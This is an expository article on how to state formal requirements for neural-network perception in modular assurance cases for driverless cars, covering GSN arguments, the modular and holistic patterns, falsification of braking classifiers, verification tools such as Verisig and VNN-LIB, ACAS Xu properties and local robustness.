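# Formal requirements for neural-network perception in a modular assurance case

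## What an assurance case is and what a perception network does

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The manufacturer writes it, and an independent body such as a regulator examines it before approving the system. According to *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), the US Food and Drug Administration changed its approval process so that makers of insulin pumps could use assurance cases, and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts them for aviation systems.

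Makers of driverless cars now face a similar demand. In June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. It is expected to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulation requires manufacturers to provide structured evidence that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). An assurance case is one way to organise such evidence.

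For a car that relies on cameras, the argument has to cover the perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about the world, such as the position of a car. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so anyone arguing that it is safe must first decide what to claim about it. A formal requirement is one precise enough for a program to check whether given inputs and outputs, or an observed error rate, meet it.

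### The parts of an assurance case

A claim is a statement that needs support, either from further claims or from evidence such as a test report. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for this field, treats claims and their support through argument and evidence as its essential concept. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that each reasoning step connects lower claims to a higher one, which holds if the lower claims and any related assumptions hold.

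Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most widely used convention is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN calls a claim a "goal" and a reference to evidence a "solution". A very small argument for the safety of a car with automatic emergency braking as it approaches a stopped car on a highway has four boxes (three claims and a strategy), a circle for evidence and an oval for an assumption.

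| Element | GSN symbol | Text in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim G1 | Rectangle | The moving car stops before it reaches the stopped car |
| Strategy S1, under G1 | Parallelogram | Argue separately about braking and about detection |
| Assumption A1, beside S1 | Oval marked "A" | The road is dry and the car travels at no more than 30 metres per second |
| Claim G2, under S1 | Rectangle | After a full braking command, the car stops within 60 metres |
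| Evidence Sn1, under G2 | Circle | Brake test report |
| Claim G3, under S1 | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below it | The perception network detects the stopped car from at least 70 metres away |

The strategy explains how G2 and G3 are meant to support G1 and adds no claim of its own. The assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. It applies to everything beneath the strategy, so the argument establishes nothing when the road is wet. The diamond under G3 marks an undeveloped claim, which the argument needs but nobody has yet supported.

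A diagram like this is useful mainly because readers can challenge the argument it shows. In the example, no box covers the step from a detection to a braking command, so G2 and G3 could both be true even if the car fails to brake. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that GSN only documents an argument and does not establish its truth.

### Arguments in separate modules

A team can divide a large assurance case into modules, each with its own argument. In the example, a machine-learning team might take over G3 and develop it in a separate perception module. The braking diagram would then keep only a copy of the claim, called an "away goal" in GSN and drawn as a rectangle with the other module's name in its lower part. The copy must not be developed further in the braking diagram, because its support belongs in the perception module.

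Anyone who cites a claim in this way also asserts that the two modules have consistent contexts and assumptions, which is easy to overlook. For example, if the perception team supports G3 only for daylight and the braking team argues for driving at any hour, the combined argument fails at night even though the claim is worded the same in both modules.

Adler and Klaes illustrate the division of labour with a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier might claim that the report is always correct if certain assumptions hold. One assumption might be that the incoming data are free of certain faults, which the maker of the component that provides the data can guarantee in a separate assurance case. No component can guarantee some of the other assumptions. For example, an infrared camera detects a worker only if body heat is detectable through the worker's clothing,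 so the manufacturer may have to restrict the clothing allowed on site.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a separate module for driverless cars, between the argument about the whole vehicle and the argument about the perception component. It connects safety requirements on the vehicle with performance requirements on the component, a link they found missing from earlier safety cases.

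### What a perception network takes in and gives out

A perception network receives an image as a long list of numbers. The camera in the emergency-braking system that Kaur and colleagues study produces colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 1.8 million numbers per image. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a high-definition video frame has more than six million. In practice, developers scale or crop such images before the network processes them.

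The form of the output depends on the task. In classification, the network assigns a label, such as "car" or "stop sign", to all or part of an image. In detection, it outputs a list of boxes, each with its coordinates in the image and a label for the object inside. In regression, it outputs one or more quantities, such as a pedestrian's position in metres. Other software then combines these outputs with data from other sensors, tracks the objects over time and chooses an action.

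Each type of output can be wrong in its own way. Paterson and colleagues describe how a road-sign detector can fail. It may miss a stop sign, so that the vehicle enters a junction at speed. It may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign. It may also recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place. If a sign for traffic leaving a motorway appears to apply to the main carriageway, the vehicle may stop abruptly among fast traffic.

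Developers usually train such networks by supervised learning. They collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its label, typically given by a person. They assume that an unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and look for a function h that approximates f. A "loss" measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss small. The real aim is for h to generalise, which means that it also works on images outside the training set. The data set takes the place of the detailed specification that a programmer would normally work from.

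Some neural networks act as controllers instead, and they are much easier to reason about. Kaur and colleagues describe a small autonomous car that drives through an empty hallway at up to 5 metres per second. Its LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, scans the walls with 1,081 rays, and a small network turns distance measurements into a steering command. They also mention a cruise control in which a radar measures the distance to the car in front, so the network's input is only a few measured numbers.

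The two systems also differ in how easily their sensor inputs can be modelled. Each LiDAR reading is a distance, and trigonometry gives its ideal value from the car's position, its heading and the layout of the walls. An observation model describes how the state of the world produces sensor data, and for the hallway it consists of a few equations. No comparably short formula gives the 1.8 million colour values that a camera records when a stopped car is 60 metres ahead. For the braking system, Kaur and colleagues use a simulator instead of equations.

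### One approach to a stopped car

Their braking system also illustrates the remaining terms. A car drives along a desert highway towards a stationary car. A radar detects obstacles up to 30 metres away, and beyond that distance the system relies on the perception network alone. When either the radar or the network detects an obstacle, the system brakes with full force.

The braking changes the car's speed and position, and so the next image the camera takes. This cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the changed world is the closed loop. The operating domain (called the operational design domain in road-vehicle standards) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including roads, weather, light and speeds. Here it might be desert highways in daylight at up to 30 metres per second.

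A frame is one camera image together with the network's output for it. The ground truth is the correct output for that image, determined by measurement, a simulator or human labels. Salay and colleagues write the ground truth as a function T that assigns the correct output T(x) to each image x. A frame (x, y) is a misperception if y ≠ T(x). If the stationary car is in view and the network gives no box for it, the misperception is a false negative. If the road is empty and the network gives a box for a car, it is a false positive, and the system brakes hard unnecessarily.

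Taken literally, this definition is very strict. A box one pixel too wide counts as a misperception, and a network that estimates positions will almost never match the ground truth exactly. Engineers therefore need to specify which misperceptions matter. One option is to set a tolerance. For example, Salay and colleagues cite a requirement from an earlier study of pedestrian detection that the estimated position be within 50 cm of the actual one. Another option is to classify errors by distance. Salay and colleagues observe that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless, and they define a category for false negatives within 20 metres.

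The range at which a miss is dangerous depends on the rest of the car, as the braking system shows. Within 30 metres the radar can make up for a false negative, so the misses that matter most are further out. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 56 metres to stop. If the network misses the stationary car in every frame until the radar takes over at 30 metres, the car hits it at roughly 20 metres per second, even with full braking from that point. A single missed frame is far less serious. At ten frames per second the car travels 3 metres per frame, so the 10 metres of slack between G2 and G3 in the example argument would cover about three missed frames.

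### From ordinary language to a formal requirement

In ordinary language, the requirement for the hallway car is that it gets through the hallway without hitting the walls. Kaur and colleagues also state it formally: for every starting position i in a set I, and every t in the set Tᵢ of time steps on the run that begins at i, the distance between the car and the walls is greater than zero. Once someone has specified I and Tᵢ, a program can check the formal version against a recorded or simulated run, without anyone having to judge what counts as "getting through".

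Engineers can gather evidence for a formal requirement in several ways, which differ in what a successful result shows. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by a program, that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Falsification is a directed search for an input or scenario that violates the property. Finding none is evidence that the property holds, but not proof. Statistical testing runs the system on a sample of inputs to estimate how often errors occur. The estimate applies to the operating domain only to the extent that the sample represents it.

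The hallway requirement describes the movement of a whole car in terms of positions and distances, but a requirement on the braking system's perception network has to be about images and the network's outputs. Kaur and colleagues encountered this problem in what they call the modular pattern, which involves showing that the rest of the system is safe if the network has some property φ (phi), and separately that the network has φ. They presented their two cars as illustrations and did not try to convince anyone that either was safe. Their results included open problems, one of which was the need to formalise requirements for perception networks to help develop tools for assuring those networks within the pattern.

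Later work on this problem ranges from hazard analysis to the review of a finished argument. A reader who has followed it should be able to judge whether meeting an assurance case's requirement for a perception network would be enough to keep the vehicle safe, and how far the evidence shows that the network meets it.

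## How the modular pattern splits the safety argument

Kaur and colleagues start from a form of argument that engineers already used for systems without neural networks. Nobody can analyse a real car exhaustively, so engineers build a model of it and analyse the model. The claim that the car is safe then depends on two others, that the model is safe and that it is accurate enough for the result to apply to the car. A neural network needs no such model, because it is already a program that an analysis tool can run. Kaur and colleagues therefore model everything except the network and connect the actual network to that model.

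Engineers can use either of the two patterns to argue that this combination is safe. In the modular pattern, they split the argument at the property φ of the network. In the holistic pattern, they analyse the combination as one system without stating a property of the network alone.

### The inference and its conditions

Let M be the model of everything except the network, N the network, and ψ (psi) the safety property of the whole system, such as "no collision". Write M ∥ N for the closed loop in which the two run together, and ⊨ for "has the property". The modular argument is then:

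1. For every network N′, if N′ ⊨ φ, then M ∥ N′ ⊨ ψ.
2. N ⊨ φ.
3. Therefore M ∥ N ⊨ ψ.

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The system branch of the argument supports line 1 and assumes φ, while the network branch supports line 2 and has to guarantee φ. The logic is simple, since line 1 covers every network with φ and N is one of them. It is much harder to make sure that a real argument has this form.

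The property that the network branch establishes must either be the φ that the system branch assumes or imply it. Suppose the system branch assumes that the network detects a stopped car in every frame within 70 metres, while the network branch shows that it detects the car in 99 per cent of test images. Line 3 does not follow, even if both teams write "reliable detection" in their boxes. The two branches can also differ in the images they cover. If the network branch covers only images from a level camera, it leaves out frames taken during hard braking, when the car's nose dips. The system team would then have to show that the closed loop never produces such frames, or the network team would have to extend its evidence to them.

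Line 1 is about every network that satisfies φ, and no tool can check them one at a time. Kaur and colleagues use an abstraction, a simplified stand-in for the network that satisfies φ. The stand-in must allow every behaviour that φ allows. Suppose φ permits a position error of up to 50 cm. A stand-in that always gives the exact position satisfies φ, but analysing the system with it shows only that the system is safe with a perfect network. The stand-in should be able to return any position within 50 cm of the true one, and the analysis has to cover the worst sequence of errors. This requirement is easier to overlook when φ is "the network never misses the car". That φ doesn't restrict what the network does on an empty road, so the stand-in must be able to raise false alarms.

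Finally, M must be faithful to R, the real system it models. The argument applies to the real car only if M ∥ N ⊨ ψ implies R ∥ N ⊨ ψ. One way to ensure this is to show that M includes every motion the real car can make, up to differences too small to affect ψ. If the model's brakes are stronger than the car's, the car can crash even if lines 1 to 3 are all true.

### The emergency-braking case, claim by claim

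Kaur and colleagues apply the modular pattern to the car on the desert highway, which relies only on its camera and network beyond the radar's 30-metre range. They assume that the only things that can vary are how far ahead the stationary car is and how far to the side. Their φ is that the network never misclassifies the stationary car.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | If the cars start further apart than the moving car's braking distance, the distance between them stays above zero | G2 and G3 |
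| G2 | The same is true of the model connected to the network | G4, G5 and G6 |
| G3 | The model of everything except the network is accurate | None (undeveloped) |
| G4 | The same is true of the model connected to an abstraction that has φ | A search for collisions |
| G5 | The network classifies correctly all images built from S, the set of car positions at which a simplified version of the network misses the car | G7 and G8 |
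| G6 | Every image that the network misclassifies comes from a position in S | None (undeveloped) |
| G7 | The sampling used to find S covers the possible positions well enough | Coverage of the sampling method |
| G8 | The network makes no errors on the images built from S | Test results |

G1 corresponds to R ∥ N ⊨ ψ and G2 to line 3 of the inference. The condition on the starting distance excludes situations where no amount of braking would help.

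G4 is the system branch here, although in the general pattern G4 is the claim about the network. The evidence for the system branch comes from a falsification tool called Breach. Because the abstraction detects the car by assumption, the search can ignore images and vary only quantities such as the starting speed and distance. Finding no collision does not prove line 1, which covers all networks that satisfy φ and all starting conditions. However, Kaur and colleagues point out that engineers could also use existing verification tools here, because the abstraction removes the network's complexity.

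G5 and G6 make up the network branch. G5 is the claim that the network makes no errors on images built from S, and G6 is the claim that any errors the network makes are on those images. If both are true, the network makes no errors at all and φ holds. G7 is necessary because sparse sampling might find only part of S.

Because the two cases are only illustrations, Kaur and colleagues did not develop the arguments fully or look for further weaknesses in them. They left G3 and G6 undeveloped to identify evidence that existing tools could not supply.

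### How the search for missed cars works

The method behind the network branch comes from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). An image with 1.8 million colour values, each from 0 to 255, can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million forms, almost all of them meaningless noise. Dreossi and colleagues search a much smaller space of realistic scenes. They place a car on a picture of a desert road and vary its sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so three numbers define each image. Kaur and colleagues keep only the two position coordinates.

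The program first picks points spread evenly over this space, using number sequences that leave smaller gaps than random sampling. It generates the image for each point, runs the network on it and records whether the network detects the car. It then interpolates between these results to get a simple function f̃ that predicts whether the network will detect the car at any position and brightness. The program compares f̃ with the network on new points and adds samples until f̃ predicts the network's results accurately enough. The points at which f̃ predicts a miss form the set S. The last step turns those points back into images and tests the network on them.

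Dreossi and colleagues applied this to the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception-v3, with 1,000 sample points. Both missed the car in some images. AlexNet did better when the car was in one of the two lanes than when it was in the middle of the road, which may mean its training data contained too few cars in that position.

To find where a classifier's errors can cause a collision, Dreossi and colleagues analyse the braking model twice, once with a perfect classifier and once with one that is always wrong. Some combinations of starting speed and distance are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. They call these combinations the region of uncertainty, and the network's errors can cause a collision only there. For example, at 25 mph and 40 metres, with a dim image of a car in the middle of the road, AlexNet missed the car and the simulation ended in a crash. At the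 same speed from 45 metres, a miss did not cause a crash.

These experiments also show why G6 is difficult to support. On 300 randomly chosen test images, f̃ disagreed with AlexNet in about 26 cases and with Inception-v3 in about 52. A disagreement would refute G6 if f̃ predicts a detection and the network misses the car, but the reverse is harmless to the argument. Dreossi and colleagues report only the total of both kinds. They also found a single position where Inception-v3 missed the car, surrounded by positions where it detected the car. If the sampling had skipped that position, f̃ would probably have predicted a detection there.

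Supporting G6 would require ruling out such isolated failures between the samples. One way to do this could be to bound how quickly the network's confidence changes as the car moves. If the confidence at a sampled position exceeds the detection threshold by m and can change by at most L per metre, the network detects the car everywhere within m/L metres of that position. With m = 0.2 and L = 0.5 per metre, one sample covers a radius of 40 cm. Kaur and colleagues mention a tool, LipSDP, that computes bounds of this general kind for a network's direct inputs. For G6, the bound would also have to cover how the pixels change as the car moves.

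G3 would need an argument for each part of the model: the car's motion, the simulator that produces the camera images and radar readings, and the braking algorithm. The algorithm is the easiest to justify because the model uses it unchanged. Engineers could check the model of the car's motion against recorded braking tests. The simulated camera images are the hardest to justify because they have to resemble real ones in every respect that affects the network.

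Even two models of nominally the same system can differ on whether a missed detection leads to a crash. In Dreossi and colleagues' model, a detection beyond 30 metres only puts the system into a warning mode, and automatic braking follows if the driver does not react. Kaur and colleagues describe a system that brakes with full force at once. A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 8 metres, so radar detection at 30 metres would be enough, and the miss that led to a crash in the other model would be harmless.

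### Why this φ is a placeholder

The property φ, "no misclassification of the stationary car", is convenient for an illustration but stronger than safety requires. Inception-v3's isolated miss was at a distance of about 5 metres, where the system uses radar and ignores the classifier. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) likewise contrasts a misclassification in the braking example that is of no concern with one that is a real hazard. A manufacturer that insisted on φ might reject a network that is good enough, when a weaker property derived from the hazards would be sufficient.

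φ is too weak in other respects. It covers one object in one scene, so a network could satisfy it and still miss every pedestrian. It also permits any number of false alarms. A network that reports a car in every image never misclassifies the stationary car, so it satisfies φ. The vehicle would brake immediately and never reach the stationary car, so G1 would also be true. The argument would be sound even though the vehicle would be useless, or dangerous to anyone driving behind it.

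The evidence for φ is also too weak to establish it, because φ rules out every error and the evidence comes only from sampling and testing. The search found errors in AlexNet and Inception-v3, so an assurance case that used either network with this φ would fail at G8. A developer could retrain the network on the images it got wrong and repeat the search until it found no errors. This would repair G8 but leave G6 unsupported.

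High average accuracy does not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows on a simulated road. It classified 95 per cent of the validation images correctly, but their search found a cluster of scenes it misclassified. In most of the simulations they ran with those images, the car hit the cow.

### The holistic pattern and the hallway car

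The assurance case that Kaur and colleagues build for the hallway car needs no φ. G1 is the formal requirement that the car never touches the walls, and G2 states the same for the model connected to the steering network. Because G2 concerns only the car's position, nobody has to define a correct steering command. G3, which states that the model is accurate, rests on two further claims, one about the LiDAR model and one about the model of the car's motion.

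The evidence for G2 comes from Verisig, a verification tool for neural-network controllers. Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a mathematical description that combines continuous change with sudden switches, and joins it to the equations for the car and the LiDAR. A second program computes a region that contains every position the car can reach from a given set of starting positions. If that region stays clear of the walls, this proves the model safe for all of those starting positions.

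Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, report how far such proofs reach. The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide. Approximation errors grow during the calculation, so they divided the strip into slices half a centimetre wide or less and checked each separately. They reduced the scan to 21 of the LiDAR's 1,081 rays and trained 12 networks on it. Verisig verified seven of the 12, taking an average of 1 to 2.5 hours per slice. With 41 rays, it handled one small network in about 3.3 hours per slice, but two of the 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours. It verified none of the networks with 61 rays.

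The model of the car and its LiDAR took up most of the verification time, and the network accounted for only roughly a tenth. A ray may hit one of several walls depending on the car's exact position, and the tool has to follow each possibility, so the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car in a real hallway with the same dimensions, giving each of the 12 networks ten runs. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs ended without a crash, compared with only 76 when the surfaces were uncovered. One network that Verisig had verified crashed in all ten runs in the uncovered hallway. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how the sensor registers a gap in the wall when a LiDAR ray bounces off a metal surface. The LiDAR model contains no such gaps, so in the assurance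 case G2 was true but G3 was false. The holistic pattern doesn't require φ, but it still requires an accurate model.

### Grounds for choosing a pattern

Replacing the network takes less work under the modular pattern. If a manufacturer retrains its perception network, the system branch remains valid as long as the new network has the same φ, and only the network branch has to be redone. Under the holistic pattern, the evidence for G2 applies to only one network, so Ivanov and colleagues had to rerun Verisig for each of theirs, although the car and the hallway stayed the same. Likewise, if the manufacturer changes the brakes, it can keep the network branch under the modular pattern as long as the system is still safe under the old φ. Weaker brakes might require earlier detection, and then both branches would need new work.

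The size of the network's input limits what a tool can prove about the closed loop. Verisig reached its limit at around 40 distance measurements, while a camera image has 1.8 million values. Kaur and colleagues concluded that closed-loop verification did not suit perception networks, which leaves falsification. Engineers can still use the holistic pattern for a camera-based car, but with weaker evidence. Dreossi and colleagues did something similar in the cow experiment, where they kept the actual network in the loop, instead of an abstraction, and searched for collisions.

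The modular pattern confines the problem of the image's size to the network branch, so engineers can hope for a proof in the system branch. If the input is small enough, they can hope for a proof in both branches. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a machine with linear dynamics. In this example, φ is a bound on the network's output for a bounded range of inputs. Existing tools can prove this bound, and a published theorem then gives the states that the machine can reach.

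Closed-loop verification also requires an observation model written as equations. The hallway example has one, though it leaves out reflections. In the modular pattern, the system branch can do without such a model because the abstraction can work directly from the distance to the stationary car. The network branch still requires someone to decide which images a car 60 metres ahead might produce. For a camera-based system, the modular pattern is therefore usually the better choice if engineers can find a suitable φ.

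### Driving networks trained end to end

The modular pattern also assumes that the system has a perception output. A driving network trained end to end turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. It may never output the position of another car, in which case a φ about detecting cars can't be applied to it. Some of these networks might also draw boxes around objects, for example for a display. An argument can rely on those boxes only if the network uses them to compute its driving commands from the image, because otherwise the steering could be wrong even when every box is correct.

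The holistic pattern is the obvious choice for a system without a perception output, but the evidence available for it is limited. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), formal verification of end-to-end networks is much less developed than benchmark testing, and benchmark results make up most of the public evidence for their safety. Hazard analysis has advanced faster than formal verification. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends an established hazard analysis method to the whole life of an end-to-end system, from data preparation and training to deployment. Such an analysis can show which failures an assurance case has to address, but it does not establish that the network avoids them.

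Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, construct part of an assurance case for SimLingo, which drives a simulated car from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. They divide the argument by function and driving situation, such as changing lanes or reversing, instead of separating perception from the rest. They develop in detail the claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The claim closest to φ is that SimLingo properly processes the information from its camera, but it is stated only in words, and no program could check an image and an output against it.

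A different approach is to add a guard that checks the network's commands before the car carries them out. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that replaces an unsafe command with the closest one its safety rules allow, so that the car can still stop in time. The guarantee holds only if the guard receives a perception output and that output describes the hazard correctly, so the assurance case needs a φ for the perception output. The modular pattern can then be used again, with the perception component that feeds the guard as N and the end-to-end network as part of M. If the guard can correct any command, the system branch does not require the assumption that the network drives well.

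Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that designers should deliberately build in such interfaces. They propose that the perception component pass on an explicit description of the scene, including its uncertainty, and report "unknown" when its inputs fall outside the conditions it was designed for. A written contract states those conditions, such as sensor quality and maximum delay, and the properties the output should have when they hold. The contract gives the two branches a common φ, but Zheng and colleagues note that it is not a guarantee by itself. Engineers still have to show that the network meets φ.

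## Why verification tools cannot start without a formal requirement

A proof that the network meets φ would be the strongest possible support for the network branch, and programs called network verifiers can produce such proofs. A verifier takes the function f that the network computes, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Training software can export f as a file, but a person has to write down X and Y because training doesn't produce them.

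### What a verification query looks like

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the task as

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P is true for the inputs in X, and the postcondition Q is true for the outputs in Y. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

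The usual language for such queries is VNN-LIB, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give its new version an exact definition. Suppose a small network controls a car's brakes from two radar measurements, the distance to an obstacle in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. Its output is a braking command between 0 and 1. The requirement is a command of at least 0.5 whenever the obstacle is within 30 metres and the closing speed is between 10 and 30 metres per second. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the query could read:

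```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input x real [2])
  (declare-output y real [1]))

(assert (>= x[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= x[0] 30.0))
(assert (>= x[1] 10.0))
(assert (<= x[1] 30.0))
(assert (< y[0] 0.5))
```

Here x[0] is the distance, x[1] the closing speed and y[0] the command. The first four assertions define X. The last one describes the outputs outside Y, because the person writing the query has to negate the requirement by hand. If the verifier reports that the query is unsatisfiable, no input makes all five assertions true, so the requirement holds. Otherwise, the verifier may return an input that makes them all true, such as 12 metres and 14 metres per second, and engineers can run the network on that input to confirm the failure.

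The word "real" in a query allows the verifier to calculate with exact real numbers, although the network in the car uses rounded ones. Roy and colleagues require the query's writer to allow this explicitly because rounding can invalidate the result. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found such failures in networks that had supposedly been proved safe.

Without the last assertion, every input in X satisfies the query, so the verifier can return any of them and engineers learn nothing about the brakes from the result. Removing the first four assertions instead would extend the search to negative distances and impossible speeds, where a failure would not matter.

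### Aircraft collision avoidance, where both sets are easy to write

The oldest benchmark for network verifiers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its network receives five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds in an encounter between an aircraft and an intruder. It chooses one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The software's designers formulated nine properties for it. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In a query for this property, X is an interval for each of the five measurements, and Y contains the other four advisories.

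Verifiers have produced useful results on systems of this kind. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, put the number of safety-related properties that researchers had verified for ACAS Xu at about 50. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, applied the verifier Marabou to a different network, from Boeing. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarises one result: the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. For an intruder on the left, this could be written as

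∀x: (d < 2750 ∧ ψ = 0 ∧ θ > 0) ⇒ f(x) < 0

where d is the distance in metres, ψ the difference between the two headings and θ the angle to the intruder, positive on the left. A negative output is a turn to the right. A second formula with the signs reversed covers intruders on the right. The analysis also exposed behaviour that nobody had intended. At the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder.

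These sets are easy to write because every input is a physical quantity with a unit and a range, and engineers know which combinations are dangerous. In collision-avoidance systems such as ACAS Xu, the desired answers exist before training. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues explain in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* that designers first calculate the advisories and store them in a large lookup table. The network compresses that table so that the system can run on limited hardware.

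### The same attempt with a camera image

The corresponding requirement for the emergency-braking system is "report a car when a car is ahead". The network takes the 1.8 million colour values of a camera image as input. Suppose it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a car. Y is again easy to write, for example as all scores of at least 0.5. X should contain the images in which a car is ahead, but a query can describe inputs only through arithmetic and comparisons on the colour values.

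Engineers could restrict each number to the range from 0 to 255, using a short program to generate the 3.6 million comparisons this takes. The resulting set contains every image of that size, including every picture of an empty road, so the requirement would be that the network always reports a car. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) argues that giving every input a fixed range leaves little chance of a useful result for a deep perception network, whichever method of analysis the verifier uses. X has to be much narrower, and four obstacles make that difficult.

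Nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when an image shows a car. Cars come in every colour and many shapes. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 26 pixels at 60 metres and about 8 at 200 metres. A dark patch of the same size may be a shadow. Seshia asked his audience, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, ask the same about a classifier that should recognise pedestrians, and conclude that a purely mathematical specification is impossible. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, consider specifying the inputs by hand no easier than programming a solution to the task itself. A program that could evaluate such a formula would itself be a car detector and could replace the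 network.

Developers can train a second network to take the place of the missing formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network g that recognises stop signs. A verifier could then try to prove that a driving network slows down whenever g detects a sign. The proof would not cover signs that g misses, so the assurance case would also need an argument that g recognises stop signs, which is the same kind of claim as φ.

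X also has to leave out images that no camera in the operating domain would record. A formula for "car" would not exclude all of these, since a picture of a car with every tenth pixel replaced by a random colour still shows a car. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will encounter usually have no precise mathematical definition. If X is too wide, the verifier may return counterexamples that can never occur, and if it is too narrow, the proof leaves out real images, such as those taken through a dirty lens or against a low sun. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) give the lack of a precise definition as a reason why the formal verification of perception was still unexplored, and propose using a simulator to define the images.

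People can disagree about the correct output for some images. A car may stand behind a lorry with only its roof visible, or a shop window may reflect a car in a side street. At 400 metres, the car in the example above is about four pixels wide. A simulator records where every car is, but somebody still has to decide whether the network should report a car that is 95 per cent hidden. Even a handwritten digit can be ambiguous. Geng and colleagues show one labelled 7 that fits their criterion for a 1. Engineers can leave disputed images out of X, but then they have to define which images those are.

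Finally, no one can show that a list of required behaviours is complete. A verifier can still check one requirement at a time, but the assurance case that relies on the results is weaker. A network could meet every requirement about cars and still miss a fallen load or a horse. Cofer lists the completeness of requirements among the open problems for machine learning in aviation. Engineers normally trace aircraft software back to its requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. He explains that neither check works for a neural network, because its individual weights do not correspond to requirements and a few tests can exercise all of its parts without revealing that a requirement is missing.

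This last obstacle also affects aircraft networks. Marabou could find the failure with oncoming intruders only because Liu and colleagues had asked about them. But these networks take only a handful of physical inputs, so engineers can at least divide the whole range of encounters into regions and check whether each has a requirement. They have no comparable way to divide up road images.

### Local robustness as a substitute

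Most research on verifying image networks avoids these obstacles by starting from a single image. Let x₀ be an image with the label y₀, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives to x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = y₀

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in x and x₀. X is therefore the set of images that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every colour value, and Y contains only y₀. A program can generate this query from any labelled image without anyone having to define a car.

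A proof of local robustness covers every image in X, which testing cannot do. With ε = 2, most colour values can take five different levels, so X contains roughly 5 to the power of 1.8 million images. The proof rules out any change of label caused by sensor noise or an attacker's tampering within those limits.

For a network that estimates quantities, the outputs only have to stay close together. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, use the condition

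∀x: ‖x₀ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖∞ ≤ δ

This version compares the network's outputs with each other, not with the ground truth. A network that places a car 3 metres too far away in x₀, and makes the same error in every nearby image, still meets the condition.

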